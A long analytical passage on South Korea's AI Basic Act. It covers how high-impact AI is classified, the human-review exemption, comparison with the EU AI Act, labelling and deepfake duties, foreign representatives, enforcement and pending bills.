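The eleventh entry allows the government to add areas by presidential decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The government has not used this power. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (Lee Keun-woo, 2026) still listed ten areas at the end of August. A decree can only add areas, so removing one would take an act of the National Assembly.

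The list classifies AI by its use, regardless of the company's industry. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, gives the example of a car parts maker, which falls under the seventh area if it uses AI to select job applicants.

The seventh area is also the hardest to define, because hiring and loans are only examples of what it covers. Lee Keun-woo thinks that staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting could fall under it. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November 2026 that it was unclear whether the area covers insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions after hiring, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). English readers can easily miss the doubt about personnel decisions, because CSET's translation uses "employment" for the Korean word *chaeyong*, which means hiring.

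### The two-step test

MSIT published its guideline on classifying high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect and adopted a revised version a week later, on 29 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). Under the guideline, a company first checks whether its AI operates in one of the listed areas. If so, the company assesses whether the AI could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The AI is high-impact only if it meets both conditions.

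Article 2(4) of the Act already contains both conditions. It leaves open how to judge the second, and MSIT added criteria for doing so. In a 2026 IAPP article explaining the guidelines, Andrew Eichen instead describes the second step as MSIT's addition to a statute that seemed to cover all AI in the listed areas.

The draft guideline of September 2025 called for weighing the nature of the right at stake and how much the AI raises the risk to it, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). Both factors point toward high impact for a system that ranks emergency patients, because lives are at stake and a wrong ranking can delay treatment. An app that books appointments at the same hospital is also part of health care, but a mistake usually means only that the patient has to make a phone call.

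The draft also listed a system's positive effects and social acceptability among the factors for companies to consider. These are odd criteria for a step that assesses how much harm a system could do, since a useful system can still do a great deal of harm. Even when its benefits are a good reason to allow a system, they are a weak reason to exempt its maker from managing the risks.

The final criteria differ by sector, according to Eichen. Whether a medical device counts as high-impact depends on its class under the Digital Medical Products Act. Korea classifies devices by how much they could harm patients, so a manufacturer can rely on a classification that the drug safety ministry already oversees.

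No such scale exists for decisions about people, so the guideline directs companies to ask whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision significantly changes a person's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. A bank that wrongly refuses someone a credit card does limited damage if another bank will issue one the next day. Wrongly refusing to refinance a mortgage could lead to a family losing its home, which is much harder to undo.

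Lee Keun-woo adds the frequency of the risk and the consequences of a malfunction to the factors in the second step. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a lawyer's guide, also advises companies to record how often harm may occur and how people use the output in real decisions. Frequency matters because even a low error rate can harm many people when a system is widely used. A screening tool that wrongly rejects 1 in 100 applicants harms 1,000 people if it assesses 100,000.

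### When a person makes the decision

In most sectors, a system's status depends most on whether a person or the AI really makes the decision. Eichen writes that a system is generally not high-impact if someone with the proper authority substantively reviews the output and makes the final decision. If the review is a formality, or the decision rests largely on the output, the system is probably high-impact.

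Lee Keun-woo compares two recruiting tools. One corrects typing errors in applications and only assists the recruiter. The other scores and ranks applicants, which in effect decides who is rejected. If the recruiter copies the ranking, naming a person on the approval form is unlikely to keep the tool out of the high-impact class. Lee Keun-woo warns that an interface with nothing but an approval button may count against the company as evidence that the review was a formality.

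The human review criterion does not apply to medical devices, whose status as high-impact AI depends on their device class. This makes sense because a doctor reviews the output of most diagnostic software before it affects the patient, so a general exemption for reviewed output would have left few devices in the high-impact category.

When the Act took effect, MSIT officials said that only vehicles with level 4 automation or higher would qualify as high-impact among the services then on the market. Such a vehicle drives itself, at least within a set area, without needing anyone to take over. Banks, employers and public offices mostly use AI to advise an employee, so their systems can fall outside the high-impact class even though their fields are on the list.

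There are good reasons to exempt AI from the high-impact duties when competent staff check its decisions and can overrule it. The exemption spares harmless tools a heavy set of duties and gives companies a reason to keep such staff, which the law should encourage.

The National Human Rights Commission and civil society groups consider the exemption too wide. Their concern is well founded, because the exemption has the same weaknesses as Article 37-2 of PIPA. People tend to defer to automated advice, and the person being assessed cannot see how the review went. Human oversight is also one of the duties for high-impact AI, so a company that oversees its AI thoroughly can avoid the other duties, including the duty to plan how it will explain results.

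MSIT can reply that its guideline already excludes sham reviews, but the company itself judges whether its review is real, and it has an interest in the answer. It would help to apply a stricter test of whether the reviewer could have reached the decision without the AI's output. A recruiter who sees only a score of 38 out of 100 can't say why the candidate is unsuitable, however much authority the job description grants, while one who has read the application can.

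AI agents make the criterion even harder to apply, because the guideline's test works best when one output leads to one decision, and an agent may make hundreds of small decisions before anyone reviews them. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, who spoke at the same seminar as Kang, pointed out that checking an agent's work afterwards may be too late to prevent harm, while approving each step defeats the purpose of using an agent. Jeong proposes that the rules separate tasks a person must approve beforehand from those the agent may complete alone.

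### A loan model at two banks

Suppose two banks use the same software to screen loan applications. The software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting those who score below 40. Loan assessment is one of the Act's examples in the seventh area, so both banks pass the first step of the test. Whether they pass the second step depends on their loan officers.

At the first bank, an officer handles 15 applications a day. She sees the score and the main factors behind it, reads the payslips and calls the applicant if something is unclear. She can grant a loan against the recommendation without asking a superior, and does so several times a month. Because she makes the decision, the model would generally not be high-impact under MSIT's guideline.

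At the second bank, an officer handles 200 applications in an eight-hour day, less than two and a half minutes each. The screen shows the score and a button marked "confirm". Officers who overrule the model must justify it in writing to a manager, and they almost never overrule it. Although an officer signs every decision, the model's score determines nearly all of them, so the model would very probably count as high-impact AI.

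Many banks will fall between the two. A bank might let the software decide clear cases and send only scores between 35 and 45 to an officer. The officer may review those files carefully, but nobody reviews an applicant who scores 20. The system as a whole would probably be high-impact, because it decides most cases alone.

The share of recommendations that officers overrule is useful evidence, but a low share could mean either that the model is good or that officers are too rushed to catch its mistakes. A bank could tell which by occasionally inserting test files with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many its officers catch. MSIT could ask for results like these when a bank relies on human review.

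A company that sells the software to both banks must assess its product before offering it, but whether the product counts as high-impact depends on how each customer's staff will work. The seller can treat the model as high-impact everywhere, or require real human review in its contracts and rely on customers to comply. Lee Keun-woo advises buyers to secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents.

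If a bank built the model itself, the Act might not apply. Kang noted that the Act's definitions of AI businesses depend on the word "provide". The bank provides loans to its customers but uses the AI only internally, so it could argue that it is neither an AI developer nor an AI-using business operator. On that reading, even the second bank would have no duties under the Act and would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted lawmakers to rule it out.

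MSIT's guidelines weaken this argument. According to Eichen, they exclude internal use for experiments, testing or reference, and screening real customers is none of these. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the word "provide" is in the Act itself. Until the Assembly or the government clarifies what it covers, an applicant at the second bank has firmer rights under the Credit Information Act than under the AI Basic Act. Article 37-2 of PIPA also gives the applicant firmer rights, but only if no person takes a real part in the decision.

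### Asking the ministry

Under Article 33, a business must review whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. MSIT opened an online window for confirmation requests on 22 January 2026 and told companies to apply only if they are still unsure after that review.

The company submits a description of the product and an outline of the training data, among other documents. MSIT weighs the factors from the two-step test. It has 30 days to answer and can extend this period once. A separate support desk gives free advice, but Lee Keun-woo notes that it does not decide whether a system is high-impact.

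Lee Keun-woo also advises companies that conclude a system is not high-impact to record which area they considered and why they ruled out a significant effect. Without this record, a company cannot prove that it carried out the review Article 33 requires, even if its conclusion was right.

MSIT's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind the courts, according to Eichen. If MSIT confirms that a hiring tool is not high-impact and a rejected applicant later sues the company, the judge could still find that the tool was high-impact. The confirmation would be useful anyway, because it shows that the company acted in good faith, and MSIT would find it awkward to fine a company for relying on its advice.

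Article 33 lets only businesses ask the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) to confirm whether their AI is high-impact. A trade union, a patients' group or a rejected applicant can only complain to MSIT, and would first have to know or guess that a company was using AI.

MSIT does not appear to have published how many companies have requested confirmation in 2026, or how many systems it has confirmed as high-impact. The nearest figure comes from the support desk, which had received 461 online enquiries by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact status, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (Electronic Times, 2026). These were requests for advice, and the count does not separate companies that only wanted to know what the term meant from those with serious borderline cases. Still, a quarter of all enquiries is a lot for a class that contained hardly anything except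 self-driving vehicles when the Act took effect.

The state has few people to deal with these questions. A parliamentary audit on 15 October 2026 revealed that the National Information Society Agency had eight employees working on high-impact AI, all with other duties as well (최 2026, *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*). The agency's plan put the work at about 30 percent. If that is each person's share of working time, the eight amount to two or three full-time posts for advising businesses, supporting impact assessments and preparing inspections. Kim Sun-min, a legislator from the Rebuilding Korea Party, called for a dedicated unit, and the agency's president promised to consider hiring more staff.

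### Korea's list and the EU's

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a comparable class, which it calls high-risk AI. An AI system can enter it in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check under EU product laws, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the law, which covers eight areas. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* sets the two lists side by side, and the differences become clearer when the areas are broken down:

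| Field | Korea: high-impact | EU: high-risk (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport | Critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, water and electricity |
| Health | Health care services, medical devices | Many medical devices, some uses in emergency care and access to public health services |
| Biometrics | Analysis for criminal investigations and arrests | Remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, where lawful |
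| Work | Hiring | Hiring and the management of workers |
| Finance | Loan assessment, with insurance unclear | Credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing |
| Education | Student assessment up to secondary school | Admission, assessment and exam monitoring, including universities and vocational training |
| State power | Public decisions that affect citizens, in general terms | Separate entries for policing, migration, justice and elections |

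Korea's list includes a few areas that the EU's does not, such as nuclear facilities, and its entry on public decisions is broad enough to cover visas or taxes. The EU's list, Annex III, is longer and more specific on work, education and biometrics. The added detail helps companies as well as the public, because an insurer can see in Annex III that pricing life insurance is covered, whereas a Korean insurer has to guess whether Korea's list covers it.

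The EU also exempts minor systems, but its exemption is narrower. Under Article 6 of its law, a listed system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only prepares a file for a human assessor. But a listed system that profiles people, by evaluating their finances or behaviour from their personal data, is always high-risk. The loan model in the example profiles every applicant, so it would be high-risk at both banks, however careful the officers were.

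The EU approach is easier to check from outside because nobody has to observe how the officers work, but it makes no allowance for the careful bank's review. Which approach is better depends on how often human review is genuine. If most review resembles the second bank's, the Korean exception will exclude many systems that should count as high-impact.

The greater difference lies in the outright bans, which Korea's drafters left out. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU law had eight prohibitions in 2025:

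- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions at work and in schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- remote biometric identification in public places, in real time, for law enforcement

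Several of these prohibitions have exceptions, and the last allows police use in some serious cases.

South Korea's AI Basic Act lists police face recognition as an area of high-impact AI, so a live system would probably be high-impact but lawful under the Act. The police might also have duties under it, because its definition of AI business operators includes government agencies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Software that reads pupils' emotions would fall under student assessment if a school used it to grade them. If the school used it only to see who was paying attention, the software might not belong to any listed area and could escape the Act's stricter rules, unless a public school's use counted as a public decision.

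Other Korean laws fill part of this gap. PIPA requires a legal basis for collecting faces from the web to identify people, and fraud and discrimination are unlawful with or without AI. But under general laws like these, a regulator or court decides whether a product is legal after it exists, whereas with a ban a company knows beforehand that it may not build it. A ban seems better for emotion recognition in schools, where parents have little choice and the science is doubtful.

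The EU's rules are also unsettled. The EU amended its law in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, as White & Case notes. The same year, the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), while Korea's equivalent was already in use. Korean companies that sell in both markets cannot assume that a system's classification in one applies in the other. Eichen warns that some systems that are high-risk elsewhere may not be high-impact in Korea, and vice versa.

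### Too vague for companies

When MSIT opened the draft enforcement decree for comment in November 2025, it said the decree would clearly define the criteria for high-impact AI and make the system more predictable, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. CCIA (2025), an American association of technology companies, had already expressed serious concern about how the September draft set the scope of high-impact AI and allowed duties to be added. It also complained that the term "AI business" was too broad and applied inconsistently. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reported that the procedure for confirming high-impact AI was one of five issues that drew significant comment.

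Eight months after the Act took effect, Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, made the same complaint, telling the Electronic Times that people can reach different conclusions about what a "significant" effect is, depending on their point of view. Sun wants the criteria in the Act or in binding regulations, rather than in a ministry notice, so that companies can predict the result.

It would be better for the statute to settle the main question, whether human review takes a system out of the high-impact class. The answer decides whether people get any protection under the Act, and MSIT can currently change it by editing a guideline. In January, it revised the guideline within a week. The detailed examples are better left in a guideline, because nobody drafting a statute can foresee which tools a hospital will buy in two years.

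MSIT is rewriting both guidelines on high-impact AI, one on classification and the other on the resulting duties. The changes are meant to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported in *정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* that the ministry aims to finish in January 2027 and publish the guidelines by the middle of that year at the latest. Because the Act itself is also under revision, companies may have to reassess their systems twice.

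Any wording will leave some vagueness. The same system can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, as with the two banks, and a list precise enough to remove all doubt would be easy to evade. But companies can act sensibly without a perfect definition. Kang reported that some are considering their own medium-risk category for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact, and urged companies not to postpone risk management until the law is clear. A company that manages its risks now has less to lose if it guesses wrong about whether its system is high-impact.

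Jeong was more cautious about new rules, arguing that the government should legislate only after assessing whether a rule would reduce the risk and what it would cost companies and society. This is sensible advice for adding areas to the list, but it is less persuasive as an argument against clarifying the word "provide", which would mostly settle whom the existing rules already bind.

### AI that manages workers

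In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other legislators introduced a bill to add to the list of high-impact uses AI that significantly affects decisions on job placement, task allocation and personnel management. 안 reports that the bill covers people who provide labour as well as employees, which includes many delivery riders and other platform workers. The bill's sponsors fear that employers will use AI to control staff excessively after hiring them, threatening job security and working conditions.

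The case for the bill is strong because an algorithm that distributes shifts or delivery orders affects a worker's income every day, while a rejected applicant loses one opportunity. The existing list explicitly includes hiring but leaves the management of workers to interpretation. The EU's high-risk list has included the management of workers since 2024, so many international companies already have to classify such systems. The government could make the change by decree, without waiting for the Assembly, but it has not done so.

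Employers can object that the category is broad. For example, software that fills a roster from employees' stated preferences allocates tasks, but few people would call it dangerous. The requirement of a significant effect should exclude most such tools, although the meaning of "significant" remains uncertain.

The bill would also leave two gaps in the Act. If a shift manager reviews the algorithm's roster each week and can change it, the system may still not count as high-impact under MSIT's guideline. And a company that builds its own software to manage its staff could argue, like the bank, that it doesn't provide AI to anyone. That argument is weaker for a delivery platform, which offers its app to riders. The bill would do little for workers in warehouses, shops and factories unless the Assembly also settled which companies the Act binds.

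## Duties, labels and enforcement

A business that offers high-impact AI has five continuing duties under Article 34 of the AI Basic Act. Article 31 also requires it to tell users in advance that a service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and to label what generative AI produces. These duties have applied since 22 January 2026. The July 2026 changes mostly strengthened AI promotion, according to Lee Kwang-wook's *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), so law firm guides from early in the year still describe the duties correctly.

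### The five duties and the impact assessment

Suppose the maker of the video-interview tool, which rejects job applicants without human review, has concluded that the tool is high-impact. The company needs a risk management plan, so it has to look for and deal with ways the tool could harm people, such as marking down applicants with a regional accent. It also needs a plan for explaining the tool's results, its main criteria and, in outline, its training data, as far as this is technically feasible. It must protect users, for example through testing and data security, and make sure people can supervise the tool and step in. It must keep documents on all this for five years.

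The company must also publish part of this material on its premises or website. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), this covers the main points of the risk and explanation plans, the user protection measures, and the name and contact details of whoever supervises the AI. The company may leave out trade secrets. Outsiders such as trade unions can read material published online without asking MSIT to investigate, though a rejected job applicant would first have to find out who made the tool, perhaps from the list of contractors in the employer's privacy policy.

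Article 35 adds an assessment of how the system affects people's fundamental rights, but businesses need only "make efforts" to carry it out. According to Eichen, a company doing the assessment identifies whom the system affects, which constitutional rights are at stake and how serious the effects could be, and records what it will do about them. The company may reuse a similar assessment made under the EU's AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

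The preference in state purchasing that rewards an assessment means little to a company that sells hiring software only to private employers.

### How developers and operators share the work

The EU's law places most duties on the company that makes a high-risk system. Korea divides them according to the stage each business controls. An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others, and an AI-using business operator offers products or services built on AI from a developer. Under MSIT's guidelines, the five duties split roughly like this:

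| Duty | AI developer | AI-using business operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Handle risks from design, data, training and testing | Handle risks in actual use, including misuse, and learn from complaints |
| Explanation plan | Document how the system works and what data trained it | Decide who gets an explanation, when and how |
| User protection | Obtain data lawfully, build in error detection and an emergency stop | Test in the real setting, take complaints, let users object and seek redress |
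| Human supervision | Define when people should step in and build the controls | Give staff the tools and authority to override or stop the system |
| Records | Keep own documents for five years | Keep own documents for five years |

An operator may adopt the measures a developer has already taken for the first three duties, provided the operator has not materially changed the system. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece about the draft decree of September 2025, Min argued that this rule frees most businesses that use AI from significant responsibility. Eichen reads the final rule more strictly, as requiring an operator to build the developer's measures into its own procedures and add whatever its own setting requires. The operator also remains responsible for human supervision and records. The guidelines do not explain what "adopting" the measures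 involves.

An operator that makes a significant and fundamental change to the AI it received also becomes a developer and has both sets of duties. Whether a change qualifies depends mainly on how closely the system still resembles the original, whether its purpose has changed, and whether the original developer could have foreseen the new use. Building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system qualifies.

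Suppose two start-ups use the same American language model. The one that builds a customer service chatbot for an online shop is only an operator, while the one that builds a tool for ranking job applicants becomes a developer. The American company cannot know every use of its model, so it makes sense to put the duties on the start-up that chose to rank applicants with it. But that start-up has to give an overview of training data it has never seen. Because it only has to do so "as far as technically feasible", it will probably be excused for some of the gaps, and applicants will then get a less complete explanation.

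A company that pays someone else to build its AI can also count as the developer if it controls the design closely enough. This stops a large company from passing its duties to a small contractor.

### Notice, labels and deepfakes

The notice and labelling duties in Article 31 apply to the business that provides an AI service to users. A person who uses the service to make a picture and posts it online has no duty under the Act.

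A business can give advance notice on the screen or in a contract, a manual or the terms of service. A sentence in the terms is therefore enough, though few people read them.

According to Digital Today, a business has some freedom in how it labels content that stays inside its service. A chatbot can show a notice before the conversation starts, and a game can tell players at login or mark the characters that AI controls. If users can download or share the content, the content itself has to carry a label. People must be able to see or hear that label, unless the business tells the user at least once in text or speech that AI made the content. In that case, the label can be one that only software can read, such as metadata.

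The rule is stricter for deepfakes, which the Act defines as artificial sounds, images or videos that are hard to tell from reality. People must be able to clearly recognise the label, and the business must consider the age of its users. A video must show a logo throughout. Artistic works may carry a less intrusive notice where a prominent one would spoil them.

Article 31 has two exceptions. A business need not give notice or label anything if it is already obvious that AI is involved, or if it uses the AI only for its own internal work.

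Companies complain most about the machine-readable option. Critics told the Electronic Times that invisible labels offer little benefit, because a business that uses one must still add a visible or spoken notice. The larger problem is that this notice reaches only the user who requested the picture, who already knows that AI made it. Someone who receives the picture later sees no notice or label unless their software reads the metadata, which a screenshot usually removes.

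Two bills from July 2026 would change these rules, as 안 reports:

- On 8 July, Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 colleagues proposed to exempt content for which AI only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background.
- On 26 July, Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed to divide the duty. Developers would add machine-readable labels, and the businesses that build services on their models would add labels that people can recognise.

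Ahn's proposal is the better of the two. A start-up that rents a model may be unable to put a reliable watermark into its output, whereas the developer can do so once for all its customers. A lawyer quoted by the Electronic Times made much the same argument. The proposal's weak point is that many developers are abroad, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to switch the watermark off.

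Kim's exemption makes sense for colour correction, since people would learn to ignore labels if every adjusted holiday photo had one. It makes less sense for backgrounds, because adding an artificial crowd of supporters behind a politician makes a genuine photo misleading. The Assembly should at least make sure that the deepfake rule still covers such a picture.

### Foreign companies

The Act applies to AI businesses abroad if what they do affects the Korean market or Korean users. Under Article 36, a company without an address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds:

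- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about 670 million dollars) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year

A smaller company must also appoint a domestic representative if MSIT has fined it for ignoring a corrective order. The representative submits the safety results for very large models, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures for high-impact AI, partly by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the company is responsible, as Lee Su-kyung's *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026) explains. The company must register the representative's contact details with MSIT and publish them online.

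The representative under the AI Basic Act mainly connects the government with a foreign head office, and its tasks do not include handling users' complaints. It is separate from the representative PIPA requires, who deals with privacy requests.

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the duty took effect, Anthropic was the only company that had both appointed and registered a representative. Google had applied and was correcting its documents, and OpenAI had not finished, according to ZDNet Korea. MSIT planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask what was delaying them.

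Several of the companies had been discussing the Act with the government since before it took effect and may not have seen formal registration as urgent. Some may be waiting for the rules to change. A bill that Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and others proposed in May would make foreign companies choose their Korean subsidiary as representative, if they have one, and keep a contact person available at all times. PIPA has had the same subsidiary requirement since October 2025. The PIPC found that 16 foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were using law firms or other outside companies instead, and recommended that they switch.

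The wording of Article 36 may also be part of the problem, since the duty to appoint a representative covers companies without a place of business in Korea. An MSIT official told ZDNet Korea that the duty depends on who runs the service, so a company with a Seoul office may still need a representative if its head office abroad operates the product. This reading fits the rule's purpose better than its wording, and a company could challenge it in court. The National Information Society Agency has commissioned a study to clarify the criteria.

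### From inquiry to fine

MSIT first conducts a fact-finding investigation under Article 40, prompted by a complaint or its own suspicion. If it finds a violation, it can order the business to stop or correct it. If the business ignores the order, Article 43 allows a fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars).

MSIT can fine a business without first issuing an order if the business fails to give advance notice that a service runs on AI or fails to appoint a domestic representative. The enforcement decree sets the fine for a missing representative at 20 million won, whether it is the first violation or the third. Lee Su-kyung points out that this leaves no room for a mild first penalty. It also means that a company's only gain from complying after its first fine is avoiding another of the same size. For a company at the revenue threshold of 1 trillion won, 20 million won is 0.002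 percent of a year's sales.

A business that does not disclose that its chatbot runs on AI can be fined at once, but missing labels and neglected high-impact duties lead only to a corrective order at first. A business that releases realistic deepfakes without labels therefore gets a chance to fix the problem, though it probably does at least as much harm as the chatbot's maker. The Assembly could correct this by allowing immediate fines for unlabeled deepfakes too.

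### What the grace period covers

In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) announced a grace period for fines. By the time the Act took effect, the ministry had widened it to cover investigations. Digital Today reports that MSIT would investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or serious damage to the country.

Lawyers describe the grace period's effect on corrective orders differently. Eichen warns companies that MSIT can still issue them, while Shin & Kim count them among the measures that MSIT has put on hold. Both can be right, because the grace period is a ministry policy and does not change MSIT's legal power under the Act to issue orders. But an order normally follows an investigation, and the ministry has promised to open hardly any. In the exceptional cases, it can still investigate a company and order it to correct a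 violation.

Otherwise, MSIT can advise companies, confirm whether their systems are high-impact and press them to comply, as it is doing with foreign companies. Its support desk keeps enquiries confidential and accepts anonymous ones.

The ministry has not publicly extended the grace period beyond its first year, which ends on 21 January 2027. It does not strictly need to, because it promised "at least" one year and set no end date. In July 2026, Seungmin Helen Lee still treated an extension as an open question. Fines for high-impact AI will probably not start in January, because the revised guidelines may not appear until mid-2027 and the ministry would find it hard to justify fining companies under standards it is about to replace.

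### Evidence from companies

The most quoted figure about the Act's effect on companies comes from before it took effect. In December 2025, Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports Korean start-ups, surveyed 101 local AI start-ups, and 98 percent said they did not feel ready to comply, according to Helen Lee.

The survey is good evidence that small companies were worried and poorly informed, but weak evidence of how heavy the duties are. At the time, the enforcement decree was still a draft and MSIT had not published its final guidelines, so no company could have prepared fully. The companies also judged their own readiness, and those worried about the law were probably more likely to respond. Many of the 101 may have needed only to add a notice and a label. The result supported a grace period in January 2026, but only a new survey could show whether small companies still need one.

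Nearly half of the online enquiries to the support desk between the Act taking effect and late September were about transparency, almost twice as many as were about high-impact status. This is unsurprising, since notices and labels affect far more businesses than the high-impact duties do. The total of 461 comes to fewer than 60 a month, which is modest for a law that covers almost every AI service in the country. This could mean that most companies understand their duties or that most have not looked into them.

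As of early December 2026, MSIT had not announced any investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act.

### Whether the Act has any force

Min calls the Act an empty shell, arguing that the government weakened it by postponing the consequences and narrowing its reach. He notes that MSIT promised in its own documents an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He also criticises the low maximum fine, the ministry's decision not to add any areas to the high-impact list, and the thresholds for foreign companies, which exempt all but the largest. He concludes that PIPA is the only law with the power to deal with AI.

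MSIT argues that nobody had tried such a law before. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director general for AI policy, told Digital Today that Korea was starting with the minimum agreed in global discussions. Because the rules were new and companies were confused, the ministry preferred to help them comply before punishing them.

MSIT has the better argument on the high-impact duties. Companies still cannot reliably tell which systems these duties cover, so they would often be fined for a reasonable guess. The EU faced a similar problem and postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. But its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Lee Kwang-wook notes.

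The duty to appoint a representative is a fairer test of guidance without penalties. It covers a small group of rich companies with large legal departments, and its thresholds are numerical. It is somewhat unclear whether the duty covers companies with Korean offices, but they could settle the matter by appointing someone. After half a year of friendly contact, only one company had fully complied. MSIT can reply that it was already talking to the others and that their views on the Act are worth more than a name in a register, but if those talks failed, the ministry would need someone in Korea to answer for the company.

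MSIT could first end the grace period for appointing a representative and giving advance notice, where the duties are clear, and keep it for high-impact AI until the new guidelines have been out for some months. Helen Lee similarly recommends a phased timetable instead of an extension, along with higher penalties. The highest fine under the EU's law is 35 million euros, roughly 2,000 times Korea's maximum, but it applies to banned uses, and Korea's law bans none. Without higher fines, ending the grace period would change little for the largest companies, which would respond mainly to publicity about a violation or an order to change a product.

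Some critics doubt that the duties would achieve much even if MSIT enforced them. ITIF argues that labels and the high-impact classification add administrative work without making companies more accountable. Civil society groups, which usually disagree with ITIF, also complain that the Act concentrates on assessments and documents and pays too little attention to whether the systems are safe. They have a point about the records, which are only useful if somebody reads them, and a ministry that rarely investigates will read few.

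### People affected by AI they do not use

The AI Basic Act's main weakness for the public is that most of its duties protect users, but the people AI harms are often not users. For example, shortly before the Act took effect in January 2026, Grok users were turning photos of real people into sexual images.

The AI Basic Act would do very little about fake sexual images of women made with xAI's service. The Act treats the people who request the images as the users, so the service would have to tell them that it runs on AI, which they already know, and clearly label the images as AI-generated. Helen Lee writes that the Act would only require a watermark and allow a fine of up to 30 million won if it was missing. Even that overstates the power of the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which would first have to order xAI to add the label and could fine the company only for refusing. A label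 would tell other people that the picture is fake, but the woman in it would still have to live with strangers sharing a sexual image of her. Article 31 requires only notice and labels, and Article 34 would not apply because image generation is not on the list of high-impact areas, so neither would oblige xAI to stop making such images.

Korea's criminal law on sexual violence covers some of the harm. People who make sexual deepfakes face prison or fines of up to 50 million won. An individual who makes one image can therefore face a higher fine than the AI Basic Act allows against the company behind the tool. But prosecutors have to find that individual, who may be anonymous or abroad, and the victim needs the images removed long before a trial.

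Loan applicants face a similar but less visible problem. Kang argued at the November seminar that applicants must know a lender uses AI before they can contest the result or seek redress. A bank with its own screening model could argue that it does not "provide" AI. If that failed, it could try to rely on the exception in Article 31 for AI used only in a business's internal work. Eichen thinks the notice duty also applies when a business uses a high-impact system to deliver a service, which would cover the bank. His reading is more sensible, because the loan decision affects people outside the bank even if the software is used only inside it.

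Business groups, by contrast, want the Act to cover less. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, proposed 19 changes to the Act. It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for outside customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). This objection is reasonable for software that summarises meeting notes but weak for software that rejects loans. The Assembly could satisfy both sides by basing the rules on whether the AI's output decides something about a particular person, whether or not the software is internal. This test would also protect employees, who would lose protection if internal AI were exempt.

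Article 3 of the Act sets out the principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. But the Act attaches no fine or order to this principle, and the explanation plan in Article 34 lets the operator decide who receives an explanation.

The Act also does little to help people get compensation. Jeong Jun-hwa, the National Assembly researcher who spoke at the same seminar, wants lawmakers to connect it with the existing rules on damages and with insurance. He also wants businesses to keep records detailed enough to reconstruct an accident. Without them, an injured person could spend years finding out whether to sue the developer or the operator. He also wants clearer rules for models that were sound when supplied but became faulty after later training or an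 update.

A bill of 2 September 2026 would do much more to protect people affected by AI. Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues proposed a separate act on an "AI basic society" and people's rights. It would give everyone the right to have AI judgments explained, to object to them and have them reviewed, and to seek redress, according to ZDNet Korea. A new subcommittee on AI rights would investigate violations and order corrections. The bill covers fields such as health care, finance, labour and welfare, with an emphasis on public services.

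People would have these rights whether or not they use the system, so a welfare claimant or a rejected borrower could invoke them. If "AI judgments" includes cases where an official relied on a score, the rights could also be broader than Article 37-2 of PIPA, which applies only to fully automated decisions. The final wording would have to specify whether such cases count and how far the rights bind private banks and employers.

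The bill's institutions are harder to defend. It would create another committee under the president, and its subcommittee would investigate some of the same decisions as MSIT and the PIPC. The bill also conflicts with the legislative framework of 6 November, which gives amendments priority over new acts. The Assembly could instead write the rights to notice, explanation and review into the AI Basic Act and let the PIPC enforce them. The PIPC already handles explanations of automated decisions, and unlike MSIT it does not have to promote the companies it investigates.

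## What the law asks of frontier models

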